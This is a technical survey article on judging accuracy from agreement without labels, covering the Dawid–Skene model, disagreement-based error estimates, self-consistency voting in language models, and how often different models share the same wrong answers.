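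With more than two possible answers, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. The last term of the identity then becomes P(both wrong) + P(both wrong with the same answer). Agreement is therefore better evidence of accuracy when the judges' errors are spread across different answers, but no better when both judges make the same error.

### What a third judge adds

Suppose the judges err independently, and equally often whichever of the two answers is correct. Two judges are still too few. An agreement of 82% could come from two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time, or from a perfect judge and one who is wrong 18% of the time. A third judge settles the matter. Let cᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. Under independence the identity simplifies to

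2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

Call the left side m₁₂ for judges 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

c₁ = √(m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃),

a formula that Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) study in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each m is 0.64, each c is 0.8, and each judge has an error rate of 10%. If the third judge agrees with each of the others only 74% of the time, the formula gives that judge an error rate of 20% and leaves the others at 10%. Without a single label, it has identified the weakest judge.

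The formula also allows c = −0.8, which means an error rate of 90%. Platanios, Poon and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their own method in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017). Reversing every true answer and subtracting every error rate from 100% fits the votes equally well. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most judges do better than chance, which is a mild assumption for most uses.

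Independence is a much bigger one. The table below shows two ways in which three judges could vote on 1,000 questions.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 529 |
| Two right, one wrong | 243 | 243 |
| One right, two wrong | 27 | 27 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 201 |
| Agreement of each pair | 82% | 82% |
| Error rate of each judge | 10% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, each pair of judges is wrong together on 21% of the questions. The only difference from the left-hand column is that 200 unanimous right answers have become unanimous wrong ones. The judges are still unanimous on 730 questions and split on 270, so the formula gives 10% for both columns, even though majority voting is right 97% of the time in the left-hand column and 77% in the right-hand one.

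### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published the standard model for inferring accuracy without labels in 1979, with doctors as the judges. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, each question has a hidden true answer, and each judge has a *confusion matrix*, a table giving the probability of every response for every true answer. For example, one doctor may often miss a disease but rarely report one that is absent, while another does the reverse. Given the true answer, the judges respond independently of one another.

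The usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current confusion matrices to estimate how likely each answer is to be the true one.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional labels, and use them to re-estimate each judge's confusion matrix.

The procedure can start from the majority vote, and it ends when the numbers stop changing. The solution it reaches may not be the best one, so the starting point matters.

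The fitted model can improve on a plain vote by giving better judges more weight. If two answers are equally common and errors are symmetric, a judge with accuracy p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)). One judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, which outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.03. A simplified version, the one-coin model, also covers questions with many possible answers. It spreads each judge's errors evenly over the wrong answers, which in effect assumes no repeated errors.

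Repeated samples from one language model don't meet the independence condition. The Dawid–Skene model requires answers to be independent given only the true answer, but repeated samples, as in Bay and Yearick's records, are independent only given the specific problem. An extreme example is a model that always gives the same answer to the same question and is wrong on 30% of questions. Three samples from it will always agree, so the three-judge formula will give an error rate of zero.

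Separate judges can also make correlated errors. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) examined more than 100 programs that laboratories around the world had built to detect irregularities in DNA. True labels were available for one of the datasets, and they showed groups of programs with strongly correlated errors. Jaffe and colleagues point out that when judges depend on one another in this way, high correlation between two of them no longer implies that both are accurate.

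Chen and colleagues show that if the model ignores dependence between judges, its estimates keep a bias that no amount of unlabelled data removes. Their correction computes each judge's accuracy from many different trios of judges and takes the median, which works if most trios contain no dependent pair. On a real task that used several rough rules in place of human labels, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.8 without the correction and 68.1 with it. Using the same number of labelled examples gave 71.8.

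Accuracy estimates are better when the questions are logically related. Platanios and colleagues combined agreement between classifiers with logical constraints, such as the rule that nothing is both a city and an animal. If one classifier identifies a noun phrase as a city and another identifies it as an animal, at least one is wrong. The resulting estimates of the classifiers' accuracy came within a few percent of the truth on four datasets. This is good evidence that the assumptions can hold well enough to be useful, although confirming it required labels.

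### Can the votes reveal dependence?

Because so much depends on independence, a way to test it without labels would be useful. Three judges choosing between two answers can produce eight voting patterns. The patterns' shares add up to 1, so any seven of them determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: how common one of the answers is, and each judge's accuracy on each of the two answers. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) solve the resulting equations exactly for independent judges, up to the mirror image described above.

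The three-judge formula uses all the figures, so none remain to check the assumption that the judges are independent. But sometimes the solution is impossible, which shows that they aren't. For example, if judge A agrees with B and with C on 90% of questions, while B and C agree on 80%, the formula gives A an accuracy of 101.6%. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also use a subtler sign. In a finite set of questions, the share with a given true answer is always a ratio of whole numbers, so if the estimate of that share contains a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, the judges can't have been independent.

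The paper calls this a nearly perfect detector but says it has limited practical use, because real judges almost always have some small correlation, which would set it off. It can also fail when the judges have equal accuracies and equal correlations, as in the table of 1,000 questions, where the independent solution looks entirely sensible.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) makes the test less strict. It uses how badly a trio of judges fails to gauge how correlated they are, and discards the worst trios. The estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes within about 1% of the truth, though even small correlations were still hard to handle. The obvious alternative, treating the majority vote as the answer key, never gives a warning. In the table, it would assign each judge an error rate of 9% in both columns.

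With four judges, one can solve the equations for each of the four possible trios and compare the estimates. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that if all four trios agree, the judges' errors are uncorrelated, and they offer experiments in support. As stated, the conjecture can't be right. If four judges make exactly independent errors, and the answer key is then changed so that some of their unanimous right answers become wrong, their errors become correlated. The trios still give matching estimates because the votes haven't changed. Matching estimates may make independence more plausible, but they don't establish it.

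Jaffe and colleagues look for groups of dependent judges. If all judges are independent given the truth, the covariance r between any two is the product of one number for each judge, so any four judges satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₄r₃₂. Large departures from this equality suggest that some judges rely on a common source. In the DNA data, the method found strong dependence without using labels, and the pattern was similar to the one found with labels.

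The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates judges' accuracy from their votes alone, can't detect a source of error that all the judges share. If every judge copies answers from the same flawed textbook and makes independent slips in copying, the votes fit the model perfectly, but the estimated "accuracy" is how faithfully each judge copies the textbook. This is a concern for language models trained on much the same text, and measuring how many errors they share requires labelled questions.

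### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A result about image classifiers seems to avoid these difficulties. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same kind of neural network twice on the same images, changing only the random starting values or the order of the data. They counted how often the two networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images. If each network has an error rate of ε, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε, but it was close to ε.

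On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, networks trained from different starting values had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. Networks that were also trained on separate images had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. Imagine training a very large number of such networks and, for each image, recording the share q that vote for "cat" rather than "dog". The collection is calibrated if a share q of the images with that vote really are cats. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an image with probability

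q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Under calibration, a share q of these images are cats, and a random network gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are dogs, and it gets each of those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. At q = 0.8, both are 32%. They match because, under calibration, the true label is distributed like the vote of one more network. If only 60% of the images at q = 0.8 were cats, the error rate would be 44%, while disagreement would stay at 32%.

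The theorem holds for any kind of model and any test data on which the collection is calibrated. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if one doesn't already know whether the collection is calibrated on that data, checking requires labels, which defeats the purpose. Kirsch and Gal (2022) report in their reply, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, that Jiang and colleagues added this caveat after reading a draft of the reply.

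Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular. They show that average disagreement is the error rate the collection would have if the true answers were drawn in proportion to its votes. Disagreement therefore equals error exactly when the collection predicts its own error rate correctly on average, which is very close to the calibration the theorem assumes. Checking this requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

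They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on an expanded set that adds pictures from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the expanded set. The calibration assumption is therefore weakest where a warning would be most useful. Test error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so the regularity Jiang and colleagues found seems to be real, and calibration doesn't fully explain it.

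Disagreement between networks doesn't always match their error, though. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement roughly matched error except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, point out that a second network may well make the same mistakes as the one under test, which makes the estimated accuracy too high. They therefore train a group of networks to disagree with the original on images it has probably misclassified, and repeat this as the group finds more. The method improved on earlier estimates across 59 tasks, but its guarantee requires the group to be either right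 or divided on the errors not yet found, because a mistake shared by the original and the whole group goes undetected.

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues also covers answers sampled from a single calibrated model, so in principle it applies to a language model. Suppose a model splits its answers 70% to 30% between two options on every question. Two samples then disagree 42% of the time. If the model is calibrated, the more common answer is right on 70% of the questions, and a single sample is also wrong 42% of the time. If the more common answer is right on only 40% of the questions, the error rate is 54%, but the disagreement rate is still 42%.

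## How often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer

Measuring how often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer requires questions with an answer key, because the model's samples look the same whether its most common answer is right or wrong. Kaihua Ding measured this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models.

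### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

Each student compared two models, or two ways of prompting one model, and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Assignments overlapped, so on average 2.5 students ran the same question under the same condition.

The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The table gives the main GPQA results. Each entry is one student's 50 samples for one question, and it counts as wrong if the most common answer is wrong.

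| Model and prompt | Wrong, all entries | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among these | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself the most, but its agreement was the least informative about correctness. Accepting only its answers with agreement of at least 0.8 would discard 23% of the answers and reduce the error rate from 52% to 48%. The accepted answers would still include about 71% of the errors, compared with about 77% if the same share of answers were discarded at random. For mini with chain-of-thought prompting, the same threshold reduces the error rate by a third.

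Chain-of-thought improved accuracy more clearly than it improved consistency as a signal of correctness. It raised the share of correct samples by about seven percentage points on both benchmarks. But the correlation on AIME rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, and Ding regards the larger rise on GPQA as borderline.

Lucky guesses partly explain why agreement is a weak sign of correctness on GPQA. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) estimates their effect for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that answers 38.6% of the GPQA questions correctly. If it knows 18.1% of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, more than half of its right answers are guesses. Lucky and unlucky guesses would look the same in the model's output, so even a perfect measure of what the model knows would have an AUROC of only 0.735, compared with 0.605 for agreement.

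Different students got many of the same errors from GPT-4.1. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran the model got agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples correct. On 50% of the questions, at least one student did. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across different wordings, although often only two or three students had run the model on a question. A few may not be errors, because some GPQA questions look ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer in the key. On AIME, confident errors were less stable, and often no single wrong number kept recurring.

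The students didn't log which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) with the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was less informative. These models are old, and none is a reasoning model.

### Where repeated errors come from

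Independent samples can repeat an error because the model tends to give one particular wrong answer to the question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers in Ding's data this explains. For each run, they used the other runs of the same question to estimate how often GPT-4.1 models gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and measured agreement when the majority was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME.

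The students' prompts may explain the rest. If different prompts favour different wrong answers, each run will have more agreement than the average over runs predicts. For five open models under a single protocol, the simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement. But the models and the protocol changed together, so Zhang, Tang and colleagues can't tell which made the difference.

A model can favour a wrong answer because of its position in the list of options. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, with the right answer placed at A, B, C and D in twelve questions each. Mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. Mini's majority answer was the same option in all three orders, regardless of its letter, on 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's was on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there,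 compared with 25% for an even spread. High agreement under one order is therefore weak evidence that the model would choose the same option under another.

Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, which is harder to explain. Part of the drop may be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Avoiding D can't fully explain it, because the right answers were evenly spread across the letters before shuffling.

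The position of information in a long input also matters. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, gave models a question and up to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. The models had to answer the question and identify that document, whose position varied. When it was at the end of 30 documents, all eight samples failed to identify it in nearly 60% of cases. Voting couldn't help because the samples all came from a model that made poor use of the same part of its input. Changing the temperature shifted overall accuracy, but the positional pattern remained.

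Byerly and Khashabi also tried eight samples on seven more natural tasks, such as summarising reports and answering questions about stories. Performance improved significantly in only three of 56 combinations of model and task. This is weaker evidence against voting than it looks, because on six of the seven tasks GPT-4o picked the best of the eight responses instead of a vote deciding. The baseline used greedy decoding while the samples used a temperature of 1.0, so the judge or the difference in temperature may have caused some of the losses.

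Other errors repeat because the model misreads the question in the same way each time. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) describes three runs of Google's Gemini on questions about video clips. In one recurring mistake, Gemini counted the same thing twice because it appeared in two shots. The majority answer from the three runs scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of a single plain call. A popular misconception in the training text can also make a model repeat an error.

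Post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give responses people prefer, could strengthen any of these tendencies. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and post-training in effect squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. They become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely answer is the same as before, but agreement on it has risen from 0.50 to 0.66, whether or not it is right. Ding points to OpenAI's report that post-training worsened the calibration of GPT-4. To test whether post-training also caused GPT-4.1's high agreement, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it.

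Making models larger doesn't seem to remove repeated errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which every sample gave the same wrong answer, and found such errors at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. According to Althoubi, they also found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on others. The low figure almost follows from the definition of semantic entropy, which measures how much samples differ in meaning, so the trend with model size is more informative. If larger models make fewer errors overall, repeated errors must make up a larger share of their errors.

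### Reasoning models

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi got around this with Qwen3, an open model with a setting that switches long reasoning on or off while the network stays the same. The experiment drew eight samples per question from two sizes of the model on five benchmarks. For each question, Althoubi computed the probability that two wrong samples match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this is

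C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. With five wrong samples, four of which give 12 and one 15, C is 12/20, or 0.6.

Switching reasoning on raised the average C in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. For the smaller model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA, where errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would give about 0.33. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough of these questions.

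Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Agreement remained a good signal, though slightly less so with reasoning on. For the smaller Qwen3 model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four benchmarks, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. Ding's figures for GPT-4.1 are therefore too pessimistic as a general guide to reasoning models. However, the errors that reasoning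 models still make are harder to remove by voting, because the wrong samples more often match each other.

There is less evidence on large commercial models, but it supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, along with altered versions of each. Of the errors with a consistency of at least 0.8, 77.7% were the same wrong answer in every altered version, as Bahuguna (2026) notes in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. In Ding's small additional check on Claude models, the largest, Opus 4.7, was also the most consistent but not the most accurate.

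### What more samples add

If 20 samples already agree, another 30 will rarely change the majority. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, in 60.3% of cases. Agreement can reduce the number of samples needed even where it is a poor indicator of correctness, because the rule only has to predict the result of the full vote. *Certified Self-Consistency* describes a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only which answer the model gives most often.

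*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that taking 20 samples from Google's Gemini 2.5 models produced gains of under 2% while using about 20 times as many tokens. Accuracy for the small Flash-Lite version on MATH-500 peaked at around 10 samples and declined beyond 15. The paper attributes the decline to models being too capable for the task. A simpler explanation is that the model's most common answer to some questions is wrong, and taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it. On the long-document questions, Byerly and Khashabi gained less than 1% by going from 8 samples to 16.

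Bahuguna measured how often voting harms accuracy on individual questions, using 64 samples from two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting slightly raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. On many questions, voting removed a small chance of a right answer, while on fewer questions it turned a moderate chance into near certainty. The share of questions harmed mainly reflects how often the most common answer was wrong, so it makes voting sound worse than it is.

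High agreement was little help in finding the questions where voting works. Llama's majority answer was right on 28.6% of questions with agreement of at least 0.75, and on 30.4% of those with agreement below 0.5. For Qwen the figures were 52.5% and 33.9%. Bahuguna does not explain this failure. Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning concentrates errors, but neither Llama nor Qwen is a reasoning model here, so that can't be the cause. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its agreement could reflect little knowledge.

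Taking fewer samples doesn't solve the problem either, because a smaller vote draws on the same distribution of answers, though its result is less predictable. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) found that voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.8% of prompts for a small Gemma model and on nearly 8% for a small Qwen model.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports mixed results for stronger models on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K. With five samples, GPT-5.2's score rose from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 78% to 74.3%. These figures are hard to trust because the much older Llama-3-70B averaged 93% per sample on the same benchmark in the records that Bay and Yearick used. A starting score of 78% suggests that the software misread or cut off many answers.

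### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

Ding's stopping rule compares finished answers, but a reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens on a single one. One way to save tokens is to interrupt the model at intervals, request its current answer, and stop when several answers in a row match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on two reasoning models and three sets of competition mathematics problems. The versions differed mainly in how many recent answers they compared, how many of those had to match, and how often they requested an answer.

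Mo and colleagues set three standards in advance, and no version of the rule met any of them. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point and required at least 10% fewer tokens. The loosest allowed a fall of 3.5 points and required at least 30% fewer tokens.

The early answers were often provisional. On 500 problems with three runs each, the first answer to appear three times in a row was right 50.5% of the time, while the same runs ended with the right answer 90.7% of the time. In one run, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct one, 46. Rewording the request while keeping the reasoning so far fixed changed the answer 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% in the final third.

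Requiring more matching answers before stopping made premature stops less common but did not eliminate them. Stopping after 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but about one stop in nine (216 in total) settled on an answer that the model would have dropped had it continued. Of these, 155 prevented a correction from wrong to right, and only 16 prevented a change from right to wrong. With 30 matching answers, 7% of stops were still premature, and the saving fell to 8%.

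DEER, which instead decides when to stop early by using the model's confidence in a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning, met all three standards. One setting used 28% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Successive answers from one chain of reasoning are based on nearly the same text, so a match between them is much weaker evidence than a match between separate samples. Mo and colleagues tested only mathematics with definite answers, and agreement may still be useful when combined with another signal.

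### Agreement between a model's output and its own review

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how well a model's checks agree with the work it produced. In their tests, a model is asked to produce something with a required property and then, in a separate call, to judge whether it has that property. For example, the model is asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then to answer the new question. They ran such tests on ten models and 491 concepts from general, medical and financial benchmarks.

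The more consistent models reproduced more mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted model, a 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This correlation doesn't show that a model's consistent answers are more likely to be wrong than its inconsistent ones. The 440 data points come from only ten models, which differ in many other ways. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell from 1.12 to 0.15 and was no longer significant (p = 0.66). Much of the association also depended on one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. A model that tends to say yes could also score well on some tests without checking anything, and Mancoridis and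 Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

If two models have similar exam scores, the study gives a hospital choosing between them a reason not to assume that the more consistent one is safer. A doctor who already uses one of the models can't use its consistency on a concept to judge whether it is more likely to make mistakes there.

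## When different models give the same answer

Repeated samples from one model tend to repeat its errors, so an obvious remedy is to ask a second model, preferably from another company. How much a match should add to anyone's trust depends on how the second model behaves when the first is wrong. Call the models A and B. By Bayes' rule, the odds that A is right, given that B gives the same answer, are

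odds before the match × P(B matches | A right) / P(B matches | A wrong).

Suppose model A is right on 80% of questions (odds of 4 to 1) and model B matches 90% of A's right answers. If B matches 10% of A's wrong answers, a match raises the odds that A is right to 36 to 1, or 97%. If B matches 60% of them, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86%.

If model A answers a question incorrectly, model B can agree with it only by giving the same wrong answer. Models miss the same questions, and choose the same wrong answers, more often than they would if their errors were independent.

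### How often models share a mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032. On Helm, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

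Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If independent test-takers who miss a question split 70/20/10 over the three wrong options, their wrong answers match 54% of the time. The 60% is therefore weak evidence that the models have much in common beyond the question itself. The cause of a match doesn't matter, though, to someone deciding whether to trust it.

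Using models from two different companies gives little protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer on questions that both get wrong. On Helm, the rate was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, though they knew of no public link between the two. In their regression, having the same developer raised the rate on Helm by only 2 percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. The fitted rate for two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

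Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%, by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28. (The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks they used, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

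Any CAPA score partly reflects the mix of easy and hard questions. If the two models in the example are always right on the easy half of the questions, and each is independently right 60% of the time on the hard half, their CAPA is already 0.15. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

In the newest study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right on 91–93% of 400 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

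If two judges each err on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items. If both are wrong 7.7 times as often as that, they share errors on about 4.9% of items, so when one errs, the other also errs about 62% of the time. A verdict they agree on is then right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for a single judge and more than 99% for two judges with independent errors.

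Faulty answer keys could account for some shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 questions. Two excellent models will both answer most of those 30 correctly and so appear to share nearly 30 errors, which could be most of their recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the error correlation among ten open judges barely changed (0.208 to 0.226). But those judges were wrong on more than a third of items, so the flipped labels made little difference. The check is much less reassuring for judges with an error rate of 8%.

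In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding compared models from different companies on a smaller scale, using 46 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models had all answered. A shared habit of avoiding option D could make wrong answers match, so Ding built a baseline that keeps each model's wrong answer letters but shuffles them across questions.

| Claude model | Both it and GPT-4.1 wrong | Same wrong option | Expected after shuffling | p-value |
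|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The matches exceeded the baseline for all three, though the Opus result could be chance. On the shared wrong answers, both companies' models agreed strongly with themselves, at about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so filtering by self-agreement first would have kept many of these errors. All four models missed six of the 46 questions. On one of the six, every model chose D where the answer key has B, and the key may well be wrong. Ding calls the check exploratory, and 12 to 15 shared errors per comparison are too few to show much about the size of the effect.

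### How many opinions a panel is worth

A common way to express shared errors is the effective number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula summarises how much information is lost and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

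Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that the best of its 15 models beat their majority vote, with 90.5% of questions right against 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

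These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because nobody can tell which model is best without labels. The nine models in Kohli's panel averaged 67.5%, so picking one at random would, on average, have scored 4.5 points below the vote's 72%. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. That is far above the vote's overall accuracy, but far below the 99.99% expected if the models' errors were independent.

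Weighting the models' votes helps somewhat. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimates each model's accuracy without labels, from how its answers correlate with the others', and gives more accurate models more weight. Its rules beat majority voting on general-knowledge questions, preference judgements and data from a maternal health programme. The main proofs assume that models err independently given the true answer, though an extension drops this assumption. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-based weights, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The two results are compatible, because weighting can improve on a majority vote and still fail where nearly every judge makes the same mistake.

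### Five voting rules on four benchmarks

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether pooling models helps when nothing outside the models checks the answers. They used five open models from three families and drew 25 samples per question from each, at two temperatures. All the questions had two possible answers. They covered facts (BoolQ, 100 questions), common sense (Com2Sense, 100), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, 35) and events after the models' training data ended (Predict-the-Future, 100). The study compared five rules:

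- choose the answer with the most votes;
- choose the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model predicts the answer will be;
- choose the answer that is more popular than the models predicted, known as the Surprisingly Popular rule.

With 125 pooled votes per question, 25 from each model, no rule consistently beat a single sample. On forecasting, majority voting performed at chance, and the other four rules did no better. Each table cell gives one model's accuracy with a single sample, then with a majority vote among 25 samples, at a temperature of 1.

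| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% → 61% | not reported | 27% → 29% | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 80% | 63% → 39% | 10% → 12% | 50% → 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% → 80% | 65% → 41% | 12% → 9% | 49% → 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 77% | 52% → 28% | 28% → 25% | 50% → 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% → 70% | 76% → 77% | 21% → 20% | 52% → 52% |

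On BoolQ, voting improved the accuracy of two models and didn't reduce that of the others. Weighting by confidence also raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 80% to 84%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-OSS-20B's 80% accuracy runs from 72% to 88%, so the study is too small to rule out gains that would matter in practice.

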